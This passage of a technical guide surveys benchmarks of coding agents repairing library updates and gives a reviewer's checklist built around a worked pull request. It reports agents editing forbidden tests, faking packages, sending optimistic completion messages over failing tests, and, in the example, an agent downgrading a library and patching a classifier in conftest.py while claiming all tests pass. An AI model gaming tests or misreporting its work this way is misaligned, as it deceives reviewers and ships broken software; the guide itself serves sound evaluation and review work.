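    text = "The lorry's colour is grey."
    assert langguess.guess(text) == "en-GB"  # if this fails, review the shim
    assert compat.guess(text) == "en"
```

The first assertion shows that `sorter` still needs the shim, and the second shows that the shim works. If the maintainers of `langguess` go back to `en`, the first assertion will fail, and the developers will know they can delete the file.

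The date matters more for a shim than for a pin, because a good shim is easier to forget. A pin eventually blocks an upgrade, and somebody asks why it is there, whereas a good shim causes no problems that would draw attention to it. The developers could make the test fail once the date has passed, but then an old release of `sorter` would no longer pass its own tests. It is usually better to put the date in the project's list of open tasks, next to the task of writing the missing rules.

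## What coding agents do when a library update breaks the tests

The earlier examples show individual agents faking, overriding or working around a library, but not how common this is. Three benchmarks from 2026 come closest to measuring it: TimeMachine-bench (Fujii and colleagues), RepoRescue (Lin and colleagues) and DEPBENCH (Luo and colleagues). Each uses real projects that stop passing their tests after an update to their libraries or programming language. In all three, the agent is supposed to adapt the project's code, and the researchers ruled out going back to an old library version. The results therefore show much more about how well agents repair the project's code than about how often they would change the library instead.

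### Recreating an update that breaks the tests

A benchmark of this kind needs the same code in two environments, one where its tests pass and one where they fail. Fujii and colleagues create these environments by hiding every Python package release published after a cutoff date, much as Mujahid and colleagues did for npm. The cutoff is the date of the project's last recorded change for the old environment and 31 July 2025 for the new one. A copy of `sorter` from autumn 2019 would get scikit-learn 0.21.3 in the old environment and a release from 2025 in the new one.

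Of the 6,883 projects whose tests passed in the old environment, 2,535 (36.8%) had at least one failing test in the new one. But the researchers had first removed the pins and upper limits from the manifests, deleted the lockfiles and moved every project to Python 3.12. So the figure applies to updating everything at once, often after several years, and an ordinary upgrade of one library is much less risky.

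Fujii and colleagues call downgrading the most straightforward way to make tests pass after a library update breaks them, but they rule it out because people migrate to new versions to get security fixes and to stop using unsupported releases. Some of the projects they collected are hard to repair in any other way, for example because a new library version calculates different results or uses too much memory. One of the researchers therefore examined 196 projects by hand and kept 100 in which editing Python files was enough to make all the tests pass within two hours. The main results come from this verified set, which leaves out any project where downgrading might have been sensible.

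RepoRescue contains 193 Python projects and 122 Java projects. Forty-seven of the Python projects no longer have an active maintainer. The other 146 are snapshots of active projects, taken just before a maintainer fixed a compatibility problem. Lin and colleagues checked that each project passed its tests in a reconstruction of its original environment and failed in a modern one. The agent gets the failing project without any description of the problem. It succeeds if no test fails and the number of passing tests stays within 5% of the original, so it can't succeed by deleting many tests.

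In 67 of the 193 Python projects, the main cause of failure was that Python itself had dropped a module or function from its standard library. Reinstalling an older version of a third-party library wouldn't fix that.

In DEPBENCH, the agent starts with a working project on the old library version and has to do the upgrade itself. Luo and colleagues collected 4,660 pull requests in which a bot had raised a library's version and a person had then changed the code or tests. They kept 203 of them: 68 for npm, 65 for Java's Maven, 40 for Go, 20 for Rust's Cargo and 10 for Python. One upgrades the file-search library glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3 in the project js-wacz. The project called `glob.sync()`, which is named `globSync()` in the new version. The agent has an hour, and its work is checked with held-out tests from the original pull request.

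The three benchmarks leave different options open:

| | TimeMachine-bench | RepoRescue | DEPBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts with | New libraries and failing tests | New libraries and failing tests | Old libraries and a request to upgrade one |
| Installing another version | No tool for it | Forbidden | Required, to reach the requested version |
| Editing the installed copy | No tool for it | Not on the list of forbidden actions | Not counted |
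| Replacing library behaviour from the project's code | Possible, not counted | Possible, not counted | Possible, not counted |
| Editing tests | Blocked in the verified set | Forbidden, and blocked in some runs | Possible, but held-out tests decide |
| What the researchers counted | Passes and unnecessary edits | Passes with and without test edits | Passes, and what went wrong in failed runs |

### How many updates agents can repair

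Fujii and colleagues tested 11 models on the verified set of TimeMachine-bench, allowing each up to 100 model calls and ten test runs per task. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 99 of the 100 projects, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 91 each, and Llama-3.3, the weakest model, repaired 52.

Newer models did far worse on DEPBENCH. The best combination of model and agent software, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 79 to 88, depending on the agent software, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 53 to 57. All ten combinations failed on the same 65 upgrades.

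Most of this gap must come from the tasks, since the model with the near-perfect score is the older one. The verified projects need small repairs. The person who checked them fixed 64 in under 15 minutes, and the median repair changed two lines. Agents working on these projects could also run the tests that decided the result. In DEPBENCH they couldn't see those tests, and many upgrades required matching changes in several files.

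A harder sample from TimeMachine-bench supports this explanation. Fujii and colleagues drew 100 projects at random from the 1,145 in the full, unchecked collection and let the models edit tests too. Claude Sonnet 4 still repaired only 75, and GPT-5 only 53. Some of these projects probably can't be repaired without a downgrade, so the best possible score is unknown.

The agent software also affects how many upgrades a model completes. GPT-5.5 completed 100 upgrades in Copilot CLI and 99 in Codex, but only 70 in Claude Code. A DEPBENCH score therefore describes a model and its agent software together, and it can't show how well the model would do in other software.

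RepoRescue compares the agents with conventional tools such as pyupgrade, which rewrites outdated Python code according to fixed rules. Pyupgrade rescued 28 of the 193 Python projects, while the five agent systems rescued between 71 and 100 if all their edits are accepted. It is less clear whether they should all be accepted, because many of them changed tests.

### Passing with no more edits than necessary

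An agent can make the tests pass and still leave a mess for the reviewer. Fujii and colleagues therefore measure edit precision, which is the share of the lines an agent changed that the human repair also changed:

$$p = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|M|}$$

*H* is the set of lines the person changed, and *M* is the set the model changed. If the person changed two lines and the model changed those two and three others, the precision is 2/5, or 40%. A project whose tests still fail scores zero, and the final score is the average over all 100 projects.

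Because failures count as zero, the score mixes two things. Dividing it by the pass rate gives the average precision on the projects that a model did repair:

| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Precision on repaired projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.0% | 78.0% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 91.0% | 54.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 90.0% | 70.1% | 78% |
| Llama-3.3 | 52.0% | 44.0% | 85% |

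GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder repaired almost the same number of projects, but GPT-5 made many more unnecessary edits. Llama-3.3 is the most precise in the last column, but it repaired mostly easy projects, which offer fewer opportunities for mistakes.

GPT-5 scored low partly because it misjudged which lines its editing tool would replace and left duplicates behind, such as an unreachable second `return` statement. In another project, NumPy had removed `np.mat`, and the error message gave `np.asmatrix` as the replacement. The person changed the function's name in two places, while GPT-5 rewrote the whole calculation with a different method for solving the equations. In theory the result is the same, but the reviewer has to check the mathematics as well as a new function name.

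Edit precision can also mislead, because it compares the positions of the changed lines and ignores what they contain. A sound repair in an unexpected place scores badly and a made-up value on the right line scores well, so the measure can't detect a false repair such as the dummy constants for pysnmp.

In TimeMachine-bench, the two leading models rarely undid an edit that hadn't helped. They usually added another, so failed attempts remained in the final change. An agent that works this way could also leave behind a temporary pin or patch it no longer needs, though the benchmark gave the models no chance to add one.

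### Editing the tests instead

Four of the five systems in RepoRescue used Claude Code with different models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The fifth was GPT-5.2 in Codex. Lin and colleagues scored each result twice, first with all the agent's edits and then after removing its edits to test files.

The four Claude Code systems fixed between 36.8% and 51.3% of the Python projects by the first score, but only between 19.7% and 24.4% by the second, so between 38% and 53% of their apparent successes depended on edits that the task had forbidden. GPT-5.2 in Codex fell only from 51.8% to 49.7%.

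The researchers then ran Kimi and GLM-5 again with test edits blocked:

| System | All edits | Test edits removed afterwards | Test edits blocked during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 51.8% | 49.7% | Not run |

Kimi had relied on test edits in 43 projects. When it could no longer edit tests, it rescued 24 of these by other means, such as the `pkg_resources` shim for cerberus. Removing test edits afterwards therefore makes Kimi look less capable than it is, because once a test edit had made the suite pass, Kimi had no reason to look for a repair in the source code. GLM-5 gained much less from the block, rescuing 19 of the 54 projects where it had relied on test edits.

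Lin and colleagues judge about 90% of the test edits to be plausible adaptations, such as moving tests from the abandoned framework nose to pytest. Many teams would accept such a change if the task allowed it. The other 10% bypassed the tests directly, for example by skipping failing tests or weakening their assertions. Most of the gap is therefore evidence that agents ignored an instruction, not that they cheated in half of their successes. This is still a problem because they would presumably ignore an instruction about library versions in the same way.

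Human maintainers edited tests less often than the agents did. In the 146 snapshots, where the maintainer's own repair is known, they did so in 9.9% of cases. But maintainers could also change the project's dependencies, which the agents could not, and 29.8% of their repairs did. Banning such changes makes it easier to measure how well an agent adapts code, but it also rules out a method that maintainers often use.

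Coding agents sometimes make a correct repair fail by editing the tests. In six Java projects, GPT-5.2 in Codex repaired the source code correctly but then broke the build or the tests by editing a test file. Removing those edits made the repairs succeed.

RepoRescue doesn't report how often agents change the library instead, though Lin and colleagues note that agents may try forbidden dependency edits in the ordinary runs, where only the instructions prohibit them. Comparing the ordinary runs with the blocked runs doesn't isolate library changes, because the blocked runs prevented test edits as well as manifest edits and package installation. The second score removes only test edits, so a pass that depended on a forbidden library change could still count if the rerun used the same altered environment.

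### How failed upgrades went wrong

The ten combinations in DEPBENCH made 2,030 attempts, of which 1,262 failed. Luo and colleagues had two models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, label every failure from the record of the run, and a third model settled their disagreements. A run could get several labels:

| Label | Failed runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 460 | 36.5% |
| Wrong behaviour after the upgrade | 397 | 31.5% |
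| Wrong diagnosis | 361 | 28.6% |
| Failed install or build | 215 | 17.0% |
| Ran out of time | 187 | 14.8% |
| No effective upgrade | 154 | 12.2% |
| Error in a service or in the agent software | 74 | 5.9% |
| Test tampering | 71 | 5.6% |

Agreement between the two models was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The order of the largest categories is probably informative, but a difference of a few dozen runs between two labels is not.

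In an incomplete migration, the agent has usually updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. In the project renoglaab, for example, the task was to move to version 1.2.0 of a client for the code-hosting service GitLab. The new version uses the number type `int64` for identifiers instead of `int`. Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, changed the type in one part of the project but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back to `int`. The held-out test failed because it required a list of `int64` numbers.

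That example also shows how strict a held-out test can be. The client's migration guide lets developers either adopt `int64` throughout or convert the values back to `int`. The agents' mixture was untidy but close to what the maintainers allow. Some of the 460 incomplete migrations may therefore be defensible repairs that differ from the one the human developers chose.

RepoRescue points to the same difficulty with project-wide changes. It identified 14 Python projects where several interacting parts had to change together. GPT-5.2 in Codex repaired all 14, and no Claude Code system repaired more than two. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Lin and colleagues assigned these difficulty levels by studying successful repairs, which excluded any project that no system had repaired.

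The label for wrong behaviour covers code that runs but doesn't do what the new version requires. It includes both library changes, such as the Gremlin override, and ordinary mistakes in the project's code, so nobody can tell from the 397 runs how many agents brought back a library's old behaviour on purpose.

DEPBENCH's closest measure of downgrades is its count of 154 runs in which the agent left the old version in place or made no upgrade that took effect. The result is the same as upgrading and then going back. But OpenCode, one of the four agent programs, accounts for 113 of these runs. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it failed to upgrade in 70 runs, compared with 7 for the same model in Claude Code. OpenCode also produced about half of all the timeouts. Many of its agents may have run out of time or stopped early, rather than decided to keep the old library.

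Test tampering was rare among the failed runs, at 71 runs. Luo and colleagues labelled only failed runs, and used this label only where an agent had weakened or bypassed a test in a way that mattered. The figure therefore can't be compared with the share of successful runs in RepoRescue that depended on test edits.

Lin and colleagues estimate that between 32% and 76% of failed sessions, depending on the system, ended with an optimistic message from the agent while tests were visibly failing. The estimate is rough because it comes from a keyword search that the researchers corrected using a sample of 30 sessions. They also found that in 30% of failed sessions the agent had reached a better state earlier and lost it, meaning that either all the tests had passed at some point or the number passing at the end was at least a fifth below its peak.

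### Instructions that change what agents do

Luo and colleagues turned what they had learned from the failures into a short set of instructions called DepUpgrader. It tells the agent to work in five steps:

1. Put the target version in the manifest and lockfile, or confirm that it is already there.
2. Read the migration guide or the installed code for that version. Write down each old call, its replacement, the edit it requires and the evidence for it, without guessing.
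3. Search the whole project for the old names, including code that wraps the library.
4. Change all the affected places consistently and leave compatible code alone.
5. Confirm which version is installed, run the tests after the last edit, search for leftover uses of the old interface and read through the final changes.

With these instructions, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 completed 115 upgrades instead of 100, and Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 105 instead of 99. Codex's gain could easily be chance, because the original scores come from one run per task. Copilot's gain is more promising, but the researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on these same 203 tasks, so both gains may shrink on new projects.

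Giving agents the migration guide is an older idea. *LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades* (Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at J.P. Morgan in which several agents use migration documentation to update Java projects. The system processed less text than the methods it was compared with.

DepUpgrader would also make some bad library changes harder. An agent that confirms the installed version at the end should notice if it has downgraded the library, and the ban on guessing would rule out dummy constants. But the instructions don't forbid an override like the one in the Gremlin case, which would pass the version check.

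An instruction's effect also depends on where the agent finds it. In Matter's experiments with packages that agents couldn't obtain, a rule against stand-ins in the project's `CONTRIBUTING.md` had little effect. Agents still faked the package in 21 of 24 runs, and many never opened the file. Asking agents to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make them pass, made no difference.

Pressure to pass the tests can lead an agent to break a good rule. Matter gave the set-up agent Repo2Run a direct rule and a tool for reporting the problem and stopping, but the tests still passed in 13 of 16 impossible runs. Repo2Run's software reminds the model after every step to get the tests to pass. When Matter removed that reminder and used a calmer prompt, the model reported the problem in all 16 runs and never faked the package. Matter made both changes together, so it isn't clear which had the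 larger effect.

TimeMachine-bench accidentally applied similar pressure by giving agents no way to report that they were stuck. In one task, the model gpt-oss-120b wrote that it had made too many edits and was out of time. The software replied that the model had to use a tool, and the model went back to editing.

A single extra request can have the same effect. In *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to remove third-party libraries from the Python web framework Flask, one at a time. The agent could add or update tests where necessary. It worked through 64 libraries in two sessions and left 27 in place because it found no safe way to remove them. The researchers then told it once in each session to remove the rest, and it removed all 27.

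The final build and tests passed, but that is weak evidence that Flask still worked as before. The agent had edited tests in 57 of the 64 removals, mostly by adding new files, and at least once it changed what an original test expected. In another attempt, a broad test run failed, and the agent decided the failure was unrelated and ran a narrower set of tests. Kitada and colleagues studied only one project, and removing a library is more drastic than updating one. Still, the agent's first answer for those 27 libraries may have been better.

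### The missing figures on library changes

There seems to be no published count of how often coding agents pin or monkeypatch a library to make failing tests pass, or of how often they edit installed copies. Researchers do count other shortcuts. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that before defences were added, agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases, read the project's Git history for the answer in 4.6% to 20.5%, and downloaded the reference solution in 1.9%. Its list of shortcuts has no category for library changes.

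*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides the nearest figure. An automated reviewer examined attempts by the model Qwen-Turbo at ordinary programming tasks and classified 8.25% of them as tampering with the test environment instead of fixing the software. This category includes changes to dependency pins, test settings, time limits, retries and the selection of tests to run. If the reviewer sorted the attempts correctly, suspicious pins occurred in at most 8.25% of them, and probably in far fewer.

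Even that upper limit may not apply to library updates, where the rate could be much higher. Most ordinary programming tasks give an agent no reason to touch a library, but when an update breaks the tests, restoring the old version is an obvious way to make them pass. Tampering also didn't seem to help, since 41% of the attempts that involved it passed the tests, compared with 60% of all attempts. But agents may tamper more often when a task is hard, so the lower pass rate doesn't show that tampering made them fail.

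The available results are also getting old. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 but used the newer GPT-6.1 Sol to label its failures, and there appear to be no published scores for models of that generation on any of the three benchmarks. Newer models may well complete more upgrades, but the contrast between Kimi and GLM-5 suggests that they won't necessarily take fewer shortcuts. GLM-5 scored higher than Kimi when every edit counted, but lower when it had to repair the source code.

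To count directly how often agents downgrade, pin or patch libraries, researchers would have to give them updates that break the tests, without restricting what they may change. The researchers could then record the library versions before and after each run, compare the installed files with fresh copies, and search the project for code that replaces library functions. They would also have to judge each change against the intended behaviour, because otherwise a pin that avoids a faulty release would count the same as one that abandons the requested upgrade.

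## How a reviewer can check a library change

A reviewer can usually tell whether a particular library change is a repair, even without figures on how often agents make such changes. The full check has eight steps. Most take a few minutes on a small pull request, and the early ones show where to spend more time later.

Suppose `sorter` has 120 tests. On Monday its developers upgraded every library in the lockfile, and three tests began to fail. Two of these check that `sorter` recognises complaints in British English. The other compares its categories with the saved list. An agent worked on the failures and opened a pull request with the message "Fixed dependency incompatibilities. All 120 tests pass." Apart from the lockfile, it had changed two files:

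```diff
 # pyproject.toml
-    "langguess>=1.4.0",
+    "langguess==1.4.0",
+    "numpy<1.18",

 # tests/conftest.py
+from functools import partial
+import sorter.model
+sorter.model.SVC = partial(sorter.model.SVC, gamma="auto")
```

The lines in `conftest.py` swap scikit-learn's classifier for one that uses the old setting of `gamma`, but only while the tests run.

### Read the manifest and lockfile before the code

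One line in a manifest can replace thousands of lines that the project runs, so the reviewer should start there, then compare the lockfile with its earlier versions in Git:

| Library | Before Monday | After the upgrade | In the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| langguess | 1.5.2 | 2.0.0 | 1.4.0 |
| scikit-learn | 0.21.3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| NumPy | 1.17.4 | 1.18.0 | 1.17.4 |

A reviewer can already ask why the agent pinned `langguess` to a version older than 1.5.2, which worked with `sorter` last week. The agent probably changed `>=` to `==` and kept the same version number.

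The lockfile can also show that a library now comes from a fork, or that an indirect dependency has changed. Libraries that belong together need particular care. *BreakGuard* (Raj, Baudry and Costa, 2026) describes a Java project that upgraded jackson-databind, a library for converting objects to and from JSON. The new release needed a class that was missing from its companion library, jackson-core, and 16 tests failed although the project's own code hadn't changed. Pinning only one of a pair of companion libraries can cause the same kind of mismatch.

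### Ask which failure each change answers

Next, the reviewer matches each change with a failing test. The `langguess` downgrade addresses the two British English failures, and replacing `SVC` addresses the failure of the saved list. The NumPy limit doesn't seem to address any of the failures. Perhaps the agent suspected a rounding error at first. A change that addresses no failure may still be useful, but it needs its own justification.

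A reviewer can also start from each test that used to fail and now passes, and look for the change that made it pass. If the pull request contains no such change, the cause may be an edit that Git doesn't track.

### Compare the release notes

The reviewer should read the notes for every release between the versions involved to see what broke and what the project gives up. For `sorter`, the notes show that the new language codes and the new default of `gamma` are deliberate, and that `langguess` 1.4.0 lacks the fixes for the memory leak and the crash on empty messages.

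Maintainers document most breaking changes. In a random sample of commits to popular npm libraries, Kong and colleagues found 295 that broke the library's own tests. The maintainers had documented 276 of them (93.6%), though sometimes only in a commit message or an issue. Venturini and colleagues found a lower rate of 78.1%, which is probably a better guide for a reviewer because it covers changes that broke other people's projects.

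A reviewer can also use documentation to find lost functionality that no test detects. The maintainers of Socket.IO, a library for live connections between browsers and servers, removed a method, and none of the library's tests failed. Several months later, a developer asked what to use instead.

If the notes are poor, the reviewer can compare the source code of the two versions. Hejderup and Gousios did this for 22 pull requests from Dependabot, a bot that proposes library upgrades, in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* (2021). For each one, they marked the changes that altered the library's behaviour, searched the project for every use of the library, and traced whether the project could reach a changed line. In three cases the project did not use the library at all.

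Whether a library change is safe can depend on the values a project passes to the library. If a function now behaves differently for numbers above 50, a project that only passes numbers below 20 is safe, but one that passes on its users' input is not. The researchers took between one and four hours to check a pull request this way, so it makes sense mainly for libraries that are very important to the project.

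The review by Chen and colleagues cites a finding that experienced developers are right only about 60% of the time when they predict whether compiled code will still work with a changed library. Because reading the change is not enough, the reviewer runs the tests in the next three steps.

### Rebuild, then run the tests at the target version

The reviewer downloads the pull request into an empty folder and runs `uv run --locked pytest`. The `--locked` flag makes uv stop with an error if the lockfile no longer matches the manifest. If fewer tests pass than the agent reported, its result probably depended on something it didn't commit, such as an edited library. Comparing the agent's installed files with a fresh copy of the library can reveal the edit. The reviewer also checks how many tests ran, because an agent can avoid failures by skipping or deleting tests.

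In this case all 120 tests pass, so the agent's message was true. But a clean environment still loads `conftest.py`, which is part of the project. To learn what the tests would find in the software that users get, the reviewer has to remove the replacement. Another run has to use the target version, if the task names one. These are all the results:

| Environment | langguess | `SVC` replaced | Pass | Fail |
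|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Monday's upgrade | 1.5.2 | No | 120 | 0 |
| After the upgrade | 2.0.0 | No | 117 | 3 |
| Pull request, clean environment | 1.4.0 | Yes | 120 | 0 |
| Same, with langguess 2.0.0 | 2.0.0 | Yes | 118 | 2 |
| Same, without the replacement | 1.4.0 | No | 119 | 1 |
| Same, without the NumPy limit | 1.4.0 | Yes | 120 | 0 |
| Same, with langguess 2.0.0 and without the replacement | 2.0.0 | No | 117 | 3 |

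The last row has the same three failures as Monday's upgrade. The agent hasn't changed any of `sorter`'s own code, so the reviewer undoes the whole fix by restoring the newer library and removing the replacement.

### Undo each change separately

Three rows of the table show what happens when the reviewer undoes a single change. Restoring `langguess` 2.0.0 brings back the two British English failures, and removing the replacement brings back the saved list failure. Everything still passes without the NumPy limit. The limit is probably left over from an abandoned attempt, and the agent should delete it unless it can give another reason to keep it.

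Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, automated this step. They took 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI with 18 models, split each patch into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, about 11% of the blocks of code in an average patch weren't needed to pass the tests.

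Few of these blocks were left over from debugging. Of the 3,987 unneeded blocks, 154 came from steps where the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem, while 83% came from steps where it was writing the fix. But an abandoned first attempt at a fix would probably count as part of the fix, so the study can't show how often agents leave one behind. The figures also cover only program code, not the manifests where a forgotten pin would be.

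A reviewer shouldn't delete a change just because the tests pass without it. When Goel and colleagues used extra inputs to examine the blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, 89% of them changed what the program did. They also removed every block that the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests passed without, and about one patch in nine then failed the task's tests. In `sorter`, raising the lower limit of `langguess` to 1.5.2 doesn't change the result of any of the 120 tests, but it prevents the crash on empty messages.

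Undoing changes one at a time can also mislead the reviewer if two of them fix the same failure. If the agent had pinned `langguess` and also patched its `to_code` function to return `en`, the British English tests would still pass with either one undone, so both would look unnecessary. After removing every change that seems unnecessary, the reviewer should run the tests again.

A reviewer can more quickly ask the agent which changes it needs, but this misses many unneeded changes. Goel and colleagues asked models to remove any part of their own patches that they couldn't justify. About two-thirds of the code the models removed was unneeded, but they removed only about a third of all the unneeded code.

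### Check the chosen version for security advisories

The reviewer should look up the exact versions in the lockfile, including those of indirect dependencies. Tools such as `pip-audit` and `npm audit` compare a project's libraries with published security advisories. Suppose `langguess` 1.4.0 has an advisory because anyone can stop `sorter` by sending it an empty message. All 120 tests pass on this version because none of them uses an empty message. Until Monday, `sorter` was using version 1.5.2, which has no advisory.

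A vulnerability's severity helps the reviewer decide how urgent it is. Of the vulnerabilities that Singla and colleagues found in versions chosen by agents, 38% were high or critical. The advisory's publication date matters only for judging the agent. If the advisory came out after the agent chose the version, the agent made no mistake, but the reviewer still shouldn't ignore the vulnerability.

### Use the program outside its tests

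Finally, the reviewer runs `sorter` as its users do, on a message in British English, an empty message and 200 messages whose correct categories the developers know. `sorter` categorizes the British message correctly but crashes on the empty one. It gets 164 of the 200 messages right, but only 10 with the `gamma` setting from `conftest.py`. The replacement has made the tests check a classifier that is nearly always wrong and that no user will run.

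Without this step, the reviewer would be relying on tests that often don't reach the library. Hejderup and Gousios studied 521 Java projects that displayed badges for testing or code quality. In the median project, the tests executed 58% of the calls to direct dependencies, but only about a fifth of the calls once indirect dependencies were included. Tests can also cover much of a project's own code and still miss most of its library calls. *FIKA* (2026) reports that the tests of pdfbox, a Java library for PDF files, cover 60% of the project but only 108 of the 591 places where it calls a third-party library.

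A test may run a library function and still miss a fault in it. Hejderup and Gousios planted more than 1.1 million small faults, such as a `>` changed to `!=`, in the libraries of 262 projects. As mentioned earlier, the tests caught an average of 47% of faults in direct dependencies and 35% in indirect ones. The study planted faults only in functions that the tests executed, so tests would miss a fault in a randomly chosen function more often. Results also varied widely between projects. In a quarter of them, the tests caught at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies, so a reviewer who knows that a test suite is thorough can reasonably rely on it more.

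Planted faults are simpler than most real changes, but the projects' tests also missed unsafe real updates. The researchers judged four of the 22 Dependabot pull requests unsafe, and the tests passed on three of those four. In one case, which the project's maintainers confirmed, the library Apache Commons Lang had changed how it measures the similarity of two strings, and this would have broken the program's logic. The libraries' own tests also missed about 19% of the documented breaking changes that Kong and colleagues checked.

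Large companies also run into this problem. Singer's *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* gives Spotify's own account of the failed upgrade it reported in September 2026. Spotify merges most of its automated changes without human review once they pass its safety checks, as this one did, and the failure affected users. Singer doesn't name the library or the cause, so we can't tell whether a reviewer would have noticed the problem. Spotify is now strengthening its checks, making changes easier to reverse, and scheduling them for hours when the responsible team is at work. The last two measures help even if another fault gets through, and a small team can copy them by merging a library change in the morning as a separate commit.

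Lin and colleagues show how much a passing test suite can leave unchecked after an agent repairs a project. They took 34 unmaintained Python projects from RepoRescue whose original tests passed again, installed each in a clean environment and wrote short programs that used it realistically. Where possible, each program used at least three public parts of the library. It also included something close to the original failure and checked the results, not just whether the library could be imported. For the projects that worked, they then ran what they call a bug hunt, looking for faults in the behaviour affected by the agent's patch.

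| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| Little evidence that the patch repaired anything | 5 |
| Failed in realistic use | 7 |
| Worked, but the patch had introduced a fault | 5 |
| Worked, but had a fault that the patch didn't cause | 5 |
| Worked, and the bug hunt found no fault | 12 |

Of the 34 projects, 22 were usable, and the bug hunt found faults in all but 12 of those. One of the faulty patches caught every error, whatever its cause, and another lost the history of the programs it had started. The sample is small. A routine upgrade should go wrong less often, because these were abandoned projects moving to a much newer version of Python.

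A whole test suite can miss a crash, as happened with PyCG, a project in the study that works out which functions in a Python program call which others. Like cerberus, PyCG needed the missing module `pkg_resources`, and replacing that fixes the obvious failure. But PyCG then crashes when another program uses it through FastMCP, a framework for offering functions to AI models as tools. PyCG takes over part of Python's import system, and newer versions of Python load one of their own modules through it before PyCG is ready. None of PyCG's 29 tests create that situation. GPT-5.2 in Codex repaired both faults, so an agent can find such a problem.

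A reviewer can also ask an agent to write tests for the places where the project calls the library, and run them on both versions. If a test passes on the old version and fails on the new one, something has changed. Raj and colleagues tried this on 89 breaking changes in Java projects. They prohibited mocks, so every test used the real library. The generated tests detected 27 of the 89 changes, at an average cost of about $0.90 per detected change. Most of those 27 caused crashes, and the tests missed most changes that altered a result without an error. The researchers used older models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. For now, a failure in such a test is worth investigating, but passing tests don't show that the versions behave alike.

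### The verdict under two task statements

The eight steps have established what the pull request does. Whether the reviewer should accept it depends on what the developers asked for. Suppose they wrote:

> Monday's upgrade broke three tests. Get them passing so that we can release on Thursday. We'll add rules for the new language codes next month.

Or suppose they wrote:

> Make `sorter` work with `langguess` 2.0.0 and scikit-learn 0.22.

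| | Release on Thursday | Work with the new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Count that matters | 119 of 120, without the replacement | 117 of 120, with langguess 2.0.0 and without the replacement |
| Downgrade of langguess | Allowed, but to 1.5.2 | Not allowed. Add rules for the new codes |
| Replacement of `SVC` | Remove it and save the new categories | Remove it and save the new categories |
| NumPy limit | Remove it | Remove it |
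| Verdict | Accept after these corrections | Reject, because the main work is still to do |

Holding `langguess` back is a sensible fix for Thursday's release because the developers have already planned a permanent one. The agent only has to replace its exact pin with `langguess>=1.5.2,<2`, which excludes the version that crashes. If the task is instead to support the new versions, the same downgrade goes against what the developers asked for.

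Replacing `SVC` is wrong under either task. The labelled messages show that the new categories are far better, so the agent should save them as the expected result.

### Signs that should prompt a question

Some features of a pull request deserve a question, but each of them can also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Question | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An exact pin without a reason | What goes wrong with other versions? | The agent always states a version when it adds a library |
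| An old version that the project hasn't used before | Where does the number come from? | The agent wrote down a version it remembered |
| A downgrade although no test failed | What was wrong with the newer version? | Users reported a fault that the tests don't cover |
| A new mock in a test that has just failed | Does another test still use the real library? | The test concerns the project's own rules, and another test covers the library |
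| Changes to libraries that the task doesn't mention | Did the agent ask for these versions? | The chosen version requires them |
| Fewer tests than before | Which ones are missing? | They covered a feature that the developers removed |
| A patch much larger than the problem | Which parts answer the failure? | Most of it is new tests and documentation |

Twist and Zhang found that agents usually state a version for the libraries they add, so an exact version alone is a weak sign that an agent pinned a library to make a failing test pass. Agents also tend to choose outdated versions even when no failing test gives them a reason to. *YUL* (2026) presents a system that prevents this by allowing only the latest version of each library. A team that adopts such a rule would need an exception for justified downgrades, which the system would otherwise block.

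A downgrade can be reasonable even when no test fails. Mujahid and colleagues give the example of a developer who updates cheerio, a library for reading web pages, from 0.12.4 to 0.14.0. All her tests pass, but her users soon complain about strange behaviour, so she goes back to the old version. A reviewer who looked only at the tests would see no reason for her change.

The size of a change is also a poor guide. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer on SWE-bench Verified, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% were to documentation. The reviewer should still read new tests with some care, because a replacement like the one in `conftest.py` is easy to overlook among them.

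### What the agent's report should state

The reviewer had to reconstruct most of this because the agent's message was two short sentences. For the corrected version of Thursday's pull request, a useful report might read:

```
Cause:      langguess 2.0.0 returns "en-GB", for which sorter has no
            rules (2 failing tests). scikit-learn 0.22 has a new default
            for gamma in SVC (1 failing test). The release notes list
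            both changes as deliberate.
Changes:    langguess 2.0.0 -> 1.5.2, with the limit ">=1.5.2,<2".
            New list of saved categories. No mocks or patches, and no
            changes to sorter's code or to installed files.
Tests:      120 of 120 pass in a clean environment.
            118 of 120 pass with langguess 2.0.0.
Given up:   The fix for the memory leak in langguess 2.0.0.
Advisories: None for langguess 1.5.2 on the day of this report.
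Other use:  Empty and British messages work. 164 of 200 labelled
            messages are correct, against 10 with the old gamma.
Unchecked:  Memory use when sorter runs for several days.
Undo:       Revert this commit. Remove the limit when sorter has rules
            for the new codes (task 58).
```

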